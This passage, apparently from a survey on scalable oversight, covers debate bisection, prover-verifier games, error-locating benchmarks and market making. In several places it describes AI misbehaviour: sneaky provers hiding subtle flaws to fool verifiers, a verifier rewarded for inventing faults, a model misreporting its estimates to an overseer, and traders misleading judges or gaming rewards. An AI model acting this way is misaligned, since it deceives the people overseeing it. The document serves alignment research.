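A constant number of judgements can still be very large. Even with *K* = 1, the published formula requires about 20 million samples of human opinion to settle one disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used the proof checker Lean to prove a version with different constants. They assume throughout that the debaters can predict people's answers accurately, and they leave open what happens when people are wrong about some of the questions.

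### Disputes between computers

The idea of halving a disputed calculation is older than AI debate. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) considered a client with a weak computer who pays several powerful servers to run the same program. If the servers disagree, the client acts as a referee and can find the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the program's length. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud services.

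This approach, called refereed delegation, also deals with the problem of reading long states. Each server sends a hash of its state, a short string computed so that nobody can feasibly find two states with the same hash. The referee compares hashes to find where the servers diverge and asks for details only there. A server cannot later change its account of a state, because the new account would not match the hash it sent.

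Blockchain networks now use such disputes to protect large sums of money. Arbitrum and Optimism process transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and post the results to it. Ethereum can't practically repeat all that work, but it can check one step. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* describes parties narrowing their dispute to a block of transactions, then to a stretch of steps within it, and finally to a single step for Ethereum to verify. Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game* follows the same pattern down to one machine instruction. According to Optimism's *Fault proofs*, a game can go at most 73 levels deep, which is enough halvings to single out one step among about 10²².

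Arbitrum's current system, BoLD, went live in February 2025. In *BoLD*, anyone who knows the correct state has 6.4 days to challenge a false claim. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) assumes that an attacker who got a false result accepted could steal about $10 billion. An honest party needs to post at most about 60 transactions to prevent this, but it can still lose if an attacker keeps them off the blockchain until time runs out.

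*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) extends refereed delegation to neural networks. A client has two or more providers train the same model, and a referee intervenes if their results differ. The referee finds the training step where the providers diverged, then the first operation within that step where their results differ, such as a matrix multiplication, and repeats only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

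Arun and colleagues divide the disputed training into more than two parts each round, rather than halving it, because the referee can easily compare dozens of hashes at once. With 20 saved checkpoints in each round, a provider has to rerun less than 6% of the training during a dispute. The guarantee requires at least one honest provider. If all of them are dishonest and give different results, the referee will accept one of the wrong results and reject the rest.

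Neural networks also violate the requirement that a program give the same result every time. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different processors add in different orders, so two honest providers can get different results.

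The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) compares two ways around this. Arun and colleagues force every machine to add in the same order. On one common processor, this made training a small Llama language model take 67% longer, and training DistilBERT, an even smaller model, took about four times as long. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly adds far more overhead, requiring at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

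*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead allows small differences in output. The researchers measure in advance how much each operation's output normally varies between processors. In a dispute, the proposer divides the network into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose output differs from its own by more than the normal amount. The two repeat this until one operation is left. That operation can then be checked against a mathematical limit on rounding error, or a small committee can vote on it using the measured variation. When the researchers attacked the system, up to 2.4% of attempts on one language model got past the mathematical limit, and none got past the measured variation.

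If the parties allow a tolerance, the first place where two runs differ may not be the crux, because the difference may be harmless. They need to agree in advance on how large a difference matters. The official faces the same question when she compares the groups' average earnings, which will never be exactly equal.

### Debates in ordinary language

An argument in ordinary language has no fixed list of steps for the debaters to search. Irving and colleagues informally tried debates between people about whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the photograph, and each debater could reveal only one pixel. The researchers found lying extremely difficult. If the honest debater pointed to the cat's green eye, a liar might call it a blade of grass, but would then have to explain why there was no green above or below it. The debaters could continue until they disagreed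 about the colour of a single pixel, which the honest debater could reveal.

Questions without such an obvious leaf were harder. In 2019 a team at OpenAI that included Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates about physics puzzles. In one puzzle, the question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. At first the debaters wrote freely in short messages. The results were unreliable even when able, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate and could interact with the debaters.

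The dishonest debaters often avoided being held to a specific claim by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them, or asking new ones to take control of the discussion. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. In many debates, both sides ended up repeating the most persuasive parts of their cases. Dishonest debaters could also break the problem up in a misleading way and then fill in the parts with true statements, which left the honest debater with no single false statement to attack.

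The team responded by structuring the debate in rounds. Both debaters gave an answer and its supporting sub-claims at the same time, then objected to each other's claims. A debater could concede or contest an objection. One contested objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate on the narrow claim in the last round. In the trials, the dishonest debater chose which objection to pursue, to make the test harder for the honest debater.

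These rules dealt with the simplest forms of evasion. A debater could no longer return to its best point when the round was about a different claim, and the judge no longer had to weigh two long cases against each other. How much the rules improved judges' accuracy is unknown, because the team had stopped making statistical comparisons so it could revise the rules faster.

Naming one claim in each round also made ambiguity more of a problem. Suppose a dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The true number is four. If the challenger disputes the first half, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the challenger disputes the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each answer is correct under one reading of "between", but together they count 5 twice. This can't happen in the bisection of a program, because everyone knows exactly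 where each half begins and ends. The team added cross-examination to force a debater to settle on one meaning, but had no solution for arguments too long or confusing for either debater to understand.

Some later experiments did not use the structured rounds. Michael and colleagues in 2023 used human debaters, and Khan and colleagues in 2024 used language models. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters in these experiments had access to a long article and tried to convince a judge with short quotations from it. They exchanged open text, and no rule made them take up one disputed sub-claim in each round. The results therefore can't confirm or refute the theory of bisection, which depends on every round being about a disputed part of the one before. Like OpenAI's judges in 2019, the judge also had to notice for herself when a debater had failed to answer a question.

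## Whether training for checkable answers locates the error

A debate relies on a challenger to find the faulty step. Prover-verifier games have no challenger and instead train the model that gives the answer to write in a way that a weaker model can check. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the original game, which uses yes-or-no questions. The prover, a powerful but untrusted model, sends one message to the verifier, a weaker but trusted model, which then answers the question. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. The two therefore cooperate when the right answer is yes and compete when it is no.

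In one of their tasks, the verifier has to decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send a pair of coordinates, and the verifier learned to look there. If the image has no plus sign, the prover sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier rejects it. So the message locates only the evidence for a yes. A verifier that answers no has looked at just one patch, but it can conclude that there is no plus sign anywhere because a prover trained to get a yes would have pointed to a real one if there were one.

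The game works only if the verifier commits to a way of checking before the question is given and before the prover commits. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to anything informative in its messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If both commit at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores the prover, because neither gains by changing alone. A verifier that sees the question before it commits can choose the rule "always say yes" when the answer is yes, which involves no checking. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier goes first, and a reliable way of checking exists, the stable outcomes are exactly those that are complete and sound.

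### Helpful and sneaky solutions

Kirchner and colleagues moved the game to language models and grade-school mathematics. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the prover's initial training had used about a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's. The prover played two roles. Its instructions told it either to solve the problem helpfully or to slip in a subtle flaw that changed the answer, which the researchers called the "sneaky" role. Every problem had a known answer, so a program could tell which solutions had got it right. Training went in rounds:

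1. A new verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains against that verifier. The helpful role earns points for correct solutions with above-average scores, and the sneaky role for incorrect solutions with above-average scores. A below-average score loses points in either role.
3. The sneaky solutions that fooled the verifier join the examples for the next round, so the same trick stops working.

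Over the rounds, the sneaky role needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and the flaws in its solutions became harder to see. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from the first round correctly worked out that Shawna was 9, then wrote 5 × 9 = 36. One from the third round calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. It used a five where the problem calls for a three, but both multiplications are right, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would accept it.

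Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether solutions written for a small model were easier for people to judge. They gave 75 contractors up to 45 seconds per solution and collected almost 16,000 judgements. For comparison, they trained another prover only to get the right answer. It began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on such solutions as on less heavily optimised ones. By the end of the game, however, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the starting model's, and the helpful prover solved more problems than that model. But its accuracy improved only about half as much as that of the prover trained only for right answers.

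Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put this loss of accuracy at a drop from 80% of problems solved to 60%. They tried to avoid it by splitting the prover's job between two models. A solver is trained only for accuracy, and a translator then rewrites each solution for the verifier while keeping the solver's answer. With small models, the translator's answers were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for the ordinary game. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people.

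Their method also makes it harder to locate an error. A translation counts as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if its steps do not, so an overseer who finds a bad step in the translation may have found a mistake that the solver never made.

### A score for the whole solution

Because the verifier gives one score to the whole solution, the official could not tell from it which part of the job-training report to check. The study of contractors has a similar limit, since Kirchner and colleagues report how accurately and quickly people judged whole solutions, which does not show whether they could have pointed to the faulty line.

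The verifier has little chance to learn where errors are, because its training examples are labeled only by whether the final answer was right. A solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer and be labeled correct. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians examine solutions from a range of open models. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set.

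A report on a training programme could also be right by accident, if an unsuitable comparison group happened to produce an estimate close to the $886 that the randomised experiment found. A verifier trained on final answers would learn to accept that report, even though the official was right about the comparison group.

One remedy is to score every step with a process reward model and treat the first step that scores below some threshold as the suspected error. Training such a model requires examples with labelled steps, which are expensive to get from people. A cheaper method is to have a language model continue the solution many times from each step and record how often it reaches the right answer. But this measures whether a step can still lead to the right answer, and Zheng and colleagues found that wrong steps often can. Automatic labels can also be too unreliable. In *Learning Process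 Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on them did very badly at finding the first wrong step.

### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench tests whether a model can locate the error in a worked solution. For each of 3,400 solutions, the model must name the earliest wrong step or say that there is none. Zheng and colleagues chose the earliest because the steps after an error are hard to classify. If a solution gets *x* = 2 when it should be 3, then does flawless algebra with 2, it is debatable whether the algebra is wrong. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) likewise separates the source of an error from the later failures it causes.

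The score, out of 100, is high only if a model finds the errors in flawed solutions and accepts sound ones. In 2024, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.9. A specialised checker with 14 billion parameters scored 75.8 in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). Plain small models, which are closer to the verifier in a prover-verifier game, do worse. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), two such models identified the first wrong step in about half of the flawed grade-school solutions and a third of the flawed Omni-MATH ones.

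Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to find. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent olympiad-level problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. The researchers then compared how well models judged a whole solution with how well they found its first wrong step:

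| Model doing the checking | Score for judging the whole solution | Score for finding the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.9 | 37.3 |

These models are at least a year old, and current ones would probably score higher. The gap between the columns is more informative than the scores. Some of the gap is unavoidable, since judging a whole solution means choosing between two verdicts, while locating the error means choosing among about nine steps on average. But the first column also gives full credit to a model that rejects a flawed solution because of a step that was sound. The official could face the same problem if a verifier rejected the report over its data cleaning, which was fine, when the fault was in the comparison group.

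Weaker models usually failed in the opposite way, by marking nearly every step as correct.

A checker also needs enough context. When Zhang and colleagues showed a model only the solution up to the step in question, it found the first error in 49.2% of cases and blamed the wrong step in 37.6%. When the model could also read the later steps, it blamed the wrong step in 15.7% of cases. Solutions often include a detour that looks like a mistake until a later step justifies it. An overseer who sees only a single leaf could easily make the same misjudgement.

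Zhang and colleagues also tried to find the first mistake in the records of AI agents doing tasks such as online shopping. GPT-4.1 found it 28.0% of the time when simply asked, but 18.7% with a binary search. Their own checker found it 54.0% of the time. A lone model reading an agent's record has no correct midpoint to compare with the one in the record, whereas a challenger that has rerun a calculation does. If the lone model picks the wrong half once, it cannot recover.

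People also disagree about where an error is. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts and added up to two more if they disagreed. They still discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts gave the same answer. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts all agreed on 47.8% of the flawed ones and 80.1% of the sound ones.

### Checking the critique

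A verifier can also describe the fault in words. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to read a proof from the beginning, stop at the first faulty step and quote it. An overseer then knows which passage to check, though that passage may contain no error.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) noticed in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that training can reward a verifier for inventing faults. Their verifier read a mathematical proof, listed its problems and gave it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts had already scored the training proofs, and the closer the verifier's score was to theirs, the more reward it received. It could therefore earn full reward on a bad proof by giving the right score and listing a fault that didn't exist.

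The researchers added a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults named in the critique exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing a fault reduced the reward even when the score was correct. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. These ratings probably overstate the improvement, because they came from the meta-verifier and the verifier had been trained to raise them. Better evidence comes from a later stage, when the two models labelled new proofs without human help. In quality checks, those labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

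Li and colleagues call this kind of training "debate-like". The verifier resembles a challenger that names a fault, and the meta-verifier resembles a judge who examines only that fault. Shao and colleagues found that checking a named fault was easier than finding one, as an overseer would hope. If a critique included the claim that, before the programme, the comparison group had earned over four times as much as the trainees, the official could check it from one table, even if she would never have thought to look.

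Critiques can also miss a fault entirely. To label new proofs, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each one and counted a proof as correct if the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reported faults. Repeated runs can catch a fault that the verifier overlooks by chance, but not a kind of fault that it never notices.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

In all these methods, the verifier has to judge whatever the prover wrote. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) lets the verifier ask questions over several rounds. In theory, a single message can prove only claims in NP, while several rounds of questions to one prover can prove claims in PSPACE, as debate can.

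Questions help because the prover cannot prepare for all of them. Suppose the prover claims that two networks of points and lines are the same apart from their labels. The verifier can pick a random point in one network and ask for its counterpart in the other. The prover can always answer if the networks match, but will sometimes have no good answer if they don't. In experiments with networks of about ten points, verifiers learned to recognise matching pairs almost perfectly this way. Questions helped most when the verifier was too weak to solve the problem alone.

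The second experiment in *Neural Interactive Proofs* was closer to real oversight. GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether Python programs did what their descriptions required, and could question GPT-4o about them. Half the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Questioning raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% compared with a verifier that had trained alone. But when the researchers later replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true answer during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate too. Some of the original advantage may therefore have come from training the lone verifier badly.

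The questions give the verifier some control over what the two models examine. It could ask what a particular line does with an empty list, much as the official could ask what each group earned in 1975. But the verifier still outputs only "accept" or "reject" at the end, and it isn't rewarded for naming the bug. An overseer could look for clues in the conversation, but the verifier's last question may not show why it rejected the program.

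### Whether the training favours honest solutions

In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the researchers let the prover decide how to break up its solution, and the verifier influenced that choice only through its scores. By the fifth round, the helpful prover solved the problem about Aliya by working out one person's age at a time, announcing each calculation before doing it.

There is a good argument that such training favours honest solutions. Every step of a sound solution can survive inspection, so an honest prover loses little by making its steps small and plain. A wrong answer needs at least one faulty step, which is easier to find when the steps are plain. A verifier that learns to distrust big leaps in reasoning therefore makes the sneaky role harder without making the helpful role much harder.

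The experiment gives this argument some support. The verifiers became harder to fool, and the contractors became better at judging the helpful prover's work. The sample contained both correct and incorrect solutions, so the contractors could not have done well by accepting everything.

But the argument assumes that the verifier can recognise a faulty step when it is stated clearly. If it can't, its score does nothing to discourage the error. In the experiment, known answers compensated for this by exposing the solutions that had fooled the verifier, and the next verifier learned from them. The official has no known answer for her report. She could train a verifier on other programmes that had randomised experiments, and hope that what it learned carried over to hers. Kirchner and colleagues suggest relying on such transfer where answers are unavailable, but they did not test it.

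A verifier may also learn to recognise something other than errors. When Kirchner and colleagues tried a different reward, the helpful and sneaky solutions developed such distinct styles that a very small model could tell them apart. A verifier could then score well without checking any mathematics. The same thing happened in the early rounds with their main reward, but it faded later. In another variant, the prover had no assigned role and earned reward only for high scores. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, but a pilot study found no significant improvement in people's judgements.

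The sneaky solutions are a more direct warning. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of each one. In later rounds the worst portion still rated very low, but the average rose, so the flaw had shrunk to a small part of an otherwise sound solution. This would help an overseer who had some way of finding the flaw. People without one seemed to do worse, since the contractors in the pilot judged the later sneaky solutions less accurately than the earlier ones. This evidence is weak, because only ten people took part and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. Hammond and Adam-Day also worry that a prover trained to mislead a verifier could become better at manipulating people.

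The results also depend on the relative size of the two models. Training behaved similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive filler. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over successive rounds, possibly because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes when playing the sneaky role. An overseer therefore can't assume that training with a stronger verifier will always lead to clearer solutions.

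Another approach is to have something other than the prover break the solution into parts after it is written. The method in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) rewrites a finished proof as a set of modules and checks each one separately, so that every objection belongs to a particular module. On the Hard2Verify proofs, it caught every error about as often as a simpler method did, and on research papers it did so more often. However, the rewriting has to preserve the original mistakes, because the checker would miss an error that the model silently fixed while restating the proof.

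## Pricing sub-questions to see which one carries the disagreement

When a verifier gives a whole report one score, the official has to guess which sub-claim lowered it. She can narrow the search by comparing her probability estimates with the model's. For each sub-claim, both estimate how likely it is to be true, and how likely the main claim would be if the sub-claim were true and if it were false.

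The official ultimately wants to know whether the programme raised earnings, which it may have done even if the comparison group was poor. Suppose she and the model agree about how much the comparison matters. Both put the chance that the programme worked at 92% if the groups were similar and at 32% if they were not. But the model is 95% sure that the groups were similar, and she gives it only 20%. Their overall estimates are:

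- Model: 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.32 = 0.89
- Official: 0.20 × 0.92 + 0.80 × 0.32 = 0.44

The model and its overseer are 45 percentage points apart. Checking the comparison group would end the disagreement, because the result would move both to 92% or both to 32%. This is a double crux with probabilities instead of yes-or-no beliefs.

The same gap can have a different source:

| | Model, first case | Official, first case | Model, second case | Official, second case |
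|---|---|---|---|---|
| The groups were similar | 95% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| The programme worked, if they were | 92% | 92% | 95% | 50% |
| The programme worked, if they were not | 32% | 32% | 83% | 38% |
| The programme worked, overall | 89% | 44% | 89% | 44% |

In the second case, the model and the official remain 45 points apart whatever the result of the check. They disagree about something else, perhaps whether a short course can help anyone find better work. The official could not tell from the overall estimates which of the two cases applied.

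### Two measures of a sub-question

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, ranks sub-questions by two measures. The value of information is how much one person expects to learn about the main claim from the answer. The value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people.

Both measures build on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probabilities *p* and *q*:

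KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Forecasters often score a prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If *p* is the right probability, switching from *q* to *p* improves the expected score by KL(*p* ‖ *q*).

Write *U* for the main claim, *c* for the sub-claim and ¬*c* for the sub-claim being false. For one person, the value of information is

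VOI = P(*c*) · KL(P(*U*|*c*) ‖ P(*U*)) + P(¬*c*) · KL(P(*U*|¬*c*) ‖ P(*U*)).

The measure weights the size of each possible update by how likely the person thinks that answer is, so a startling answer adds little if the person considers it almost impossible. The value is highest when the answer would settle the main claim completely, so it helps to express the value as a share of that maximum. In the first case, the value of the comparison-group question is about 19% of the maximum for the official and 15% for the model.

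For two people *a* and *b*, the disagreement *D* is what each would gain by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right:

*D* = KL(P*ₐ*(*U*) ‖ P*ᵦ*(*U*)) + KL(P*ᵦ*(*U*) ‖ P*ₐ*(*U*))

The value of discrimination is the disagreement now, minus the disagreement they should expect after the answer:

VOD = *D* − [P(*c*) · *D*(if *c*) + P(¬*c*) · *D*(if ¬*c*)]

The two parties may assign different values to P(*c*), so Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of their odds. In the first case, the model's odds of 19 to 1 and the official's odds of 1 to 4 give about 2.2 to 1, or a probability of 69%.

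With logarithms to base 10, the disagreement in both cases is now 0.456. In the first case it falls to zero after the check, so the value of discrimination is also 0.456, or 100% of the disagreement. In the second case, the expected disagreement rises slightly to 0.491, giving a value of −0.035. It rises even though the gap in percentage points stays the same, because the formula uses odds, and in odds the gap between 95% and 50% is wider than the gap between 89% and 44%. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question with a positive value a convergent crux and one with a negative value a divergent crux.

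In the earlier example, the model gave each of the report's four sub-claims a probability of 95% and the official gave each 80%. By these measures, settling any one of the four should remove about 28% of their disagreement. Since all four have the same value, she might as well start with the one that is easiest to check.

Another calculation combines the model's possible updates with the official's probability for each answer to show where one party expects the other to be surprised. In the first case, the official should expect the model to learn roughly fourteen times as much from the check as the model itself expects to. Rosenberg and colleagues note that such a difference is an opportunity for a bet.

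### Pricing a disagreement about AI risk

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tried these measures on 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a near-total collapse without recovery. Half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting world events, and half were experts worried about AI. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. They and the researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030, and the participants forecast the most promising ones.

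The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar AI evaluation group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of a sceptic and a worried expert, learning the answer should narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

Eight weeks of discussion did not bring the groups much closer either. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts' fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six experts who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

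The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, suggests that a large disagreement probably never rests on one question, because if it did, people would already disagree less. This is plausible for people who have argued about a subject for years, but less so for the official and the model, since possibly neither has looked at the earnings table yet. The institute also did not ask how answers to different questions were related, so several cruxes together might have closed more of the gap.

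The two groups mostly found different questions informative. The worried experts would learn most from questions about economic growth and research on making AI safe, and the sceptics from questions about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. An overseer who chose the question most informative to her could therefore choose one whose answer would not change the model's view.

One of the questions was whether an AI system would solve one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030. OpenAI's agents did so in September 2026 by solving the Navier–Stokes problem. At least half of the sceptics had expected the answer to tell them nothing about the risk, and for the median worried expert the question had about a twentieth of the value of the group's best question. An impressive result that everyone can check may therefore have little to do with what they disagree about.

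A question can also have a high value without being about the reasons for a claim. The sceptics' most informative question was whether other superforecasters would come to see the risk as 5% or more. The worried experts' second most informative question was whether at least three of five named researchers would halve their estimates. Likewise, the official and the model might move closer to agreement after learning that most economists reject the report, but she still wouldn't know what was wrong with it.

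### Finding better questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether interviews could produce more informative questions. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters to name events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view.

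Among questions with an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Over all time periods, nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten website questions. But the website questions were not written for this purpose, so they were easy to beat. The best question overall, about AI causing mass deaths with no effective response, scored only 6.34% of the maximum.

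This study measured the value of information to eight rather sceptical forecasters. It did not measure whether the answers would bring them closer to agreeing with the experts who had suggested the questions.

Small changes in a question may reverse the direction of the update. The experts in McCaslin and colleagues' study thought extinction more likely if AI systems had first frozen many people's assets or stopped them from voting. In the earlier study, a similar group thought extinction less likely if AI had first caused a series of deadly or costly disasters, mainly because society might respond. In reply to a reader's question, the Forecasting Research Institute said the difference might be due to the wording or to chance, since only four to six experts had answered each question in the later study.

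In both studies, people predicted how they would change their minds, but for most of the questions it is not yet known whether they will. Both studies were also about distant events. The official's sub-questions are about records that already exist, so she could check the comparison group this week and see whether the model's estimate changes as predicted.

A model could also make the method much less work. McCaslin and colleagues considered the labour of interviewing experts and writing questions a major drawback. A model could estimate the probabilities for every branch of a decomposition tree in minutes, and the official would only have to add her own for the branches near the top.

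However, the model might not report its actual estimates. In the first case, it could put the chance that the programme worked at 89% whether or not the groups were similar. The calculated value of checking the comparison group would then fall by about half, and another sub-claim might rank above it. The official can check whether the model's figures are consistent, but consistent figures can still be false. Checking the comparison group would test only the model's estimate of whether the groups were similar. To test the other figures, she would need to know whether the programme worked, which she cannot know. She needs some other reason for the model to report honestly.

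### Rewarding a model for changing the forecast

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed training two models together. One, the predictor, estimates what a person will think at the end of a discussion. The other, the trader, looks for arguments that will prove the estimate wrong. For a yes-or-no question, the training works as follows:

1. The predictor gives the probability that the person will end up saying yes.
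2. The trader sees this prediction and writes an argument to move the person as far from it as possible.
3. The predictor takes the argument into account and makes a new prediction, and the trader responds again.
4. When the predictions stop changing, the person reads all the arguments and gives a final estimate.

The predictor's reward depends on how close each of its predictions was to the person's final estimate, and the trader's depends on how far each argument moved the next prediction.

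The name comes from a comparison with a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. A trader who could make the event more likely would profit by buying shares and then doing so. If the price stays stable with such traders present, it probably already reflects everything they could do. In Hubinger's scheme, the event is the person's final opinion and the traders' actions are arguments. A stable prediction should therefore show what the person would think after hearing every argument that could sway her.

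For the training report, the predictor might start at 89%. The trader points out how much more the comparison group had earned before the programme, and the prediction drops to 40%. A drop that large suggests much of the disagreement is about the comparison group.

As training goes on, though, the predictor learns to account for the objection in advance and starts near 40%. The trader can no longer move it, so no large drop points to a particular sub-claim. Hubinger would discard the trader after training and use only the predictor, which would give the official a forecast of her own considered opinion without showing her which fact it depended on. To find the disputed claim, she could keep the trader and note which of its arguments changed her own estimate most.

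### What the judge has to do

A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that market making demands more of the judge than debate does. The judge in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments she has read, while a debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better.

The commenter's example is adding a long list of numbers when each argument can mention only two of them. A debate can settle the total earnings of 1,024 trainees by halving the list about ten times, because the judge can trust the total for any half that the opponent chose not to dispute. In market making, the judge has no such reason to trust the trader's total for half the list, so she needs about a thousand arguments to build up the sum herself. The commenter compared market making to the complexity class NP and debate to PSPACE.

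Hubinger replied that the trader could quote the predictor's answers to smaller questions. Suppose the judge listens to only two kinds of argument. In the first, the trader shows her a single number on the list. In the second, the trader quotes the predictor's totals for the two halves and adds them, so she never has to check more than one addition. If the predictor is wrong about a list with one number, the trader can profit by showing that number, so the predictor learns to get such lists right. It then has to get lists of two right, or the trader could profit by adding the two correct answers, and the same reasoning extends to longer lists.

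The commenter accepted this for addition but doubted that it would work in general, because many claims don't break down into obviously simpler ones. A predictor might defend the false claim that 2 + 5 = 8 by saying that 8 − 5 = 2, and then defend that answer by saying that 2 + 5 = 8. In longer calculations, the judge might see that each step followed from the other without noticing that both were wrong. Debate is also open to circular arguments, but an opponent can point out the circle if it is short enough to fit in the debate.

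A trader could also persuade the judge with a quick but misleading argument. It might show her the numbers 20 and 30 from a list of a hundred, say that it had picked them at random, and estimate a total of 2,500. If they were actually among the largest in the list, the true total might be about 1,000. Hubinger hoped that a later argument would correct the judge's mistake, and that the trader would therefore gain nothing by misleading her.

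### Information in small pieces

Rewarding the trader for moving the price also encourages it to release information a little at a time. Katja Grace earlier suggested paying a possible liar whenever its information changed the buyer's mind. Paul Christiano concluded that this would not work, because the liar could earn more by dividing its information into ever smaller pieces.

An example with coins, adapted from the comments on Hubinger's post, shows why. A judge wants to know how many of 100 coins landed heads, and counts each coin she has not seen as half a head, so her estimate starts at 50. A trader that shows her all the coins at once will typically move the estimate by about four. If it shows them one at a time, each coin moves the estimate up or down by half a head, and these movements add up to 50. Most of them cancel out, but the trader earns a reward for each one.

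Hubinger's answer is to train the trader to be myopic, so that it cares only about the reward for its current argument. A myopic trader would reveal at once everything that pushed in its chosen direction. Hubinger thinks planning across several steps would be easier to detect than planning beyond the end of a whole debate, which the debate method also has to rule out.

The commenter still doubted that training would lead to the truth. If the predictor announced the correct number of heads at the start and never changed it, the trader would earn nothing. But a trader that sometimes showed a random coin and sometimes stayed silent would keep the predictor uncertain and earn something at every step. Hubinger replied that a properly myopic trader would take the predictor as given and would not choose a strategy to influence how it learned. He acknowledged that ordinary training does not guarantee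 this kind of myopia.

### Tests with language models

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version on 16 language models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. The same model acted as a predictor, which answered a question with a probability and its reasons, and as a trader, which argued for a different probability. The exchange continued until the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other or the predictor had given ten answers. The five question sets covered common misconceptions, everyday knowledge and moral judgements.

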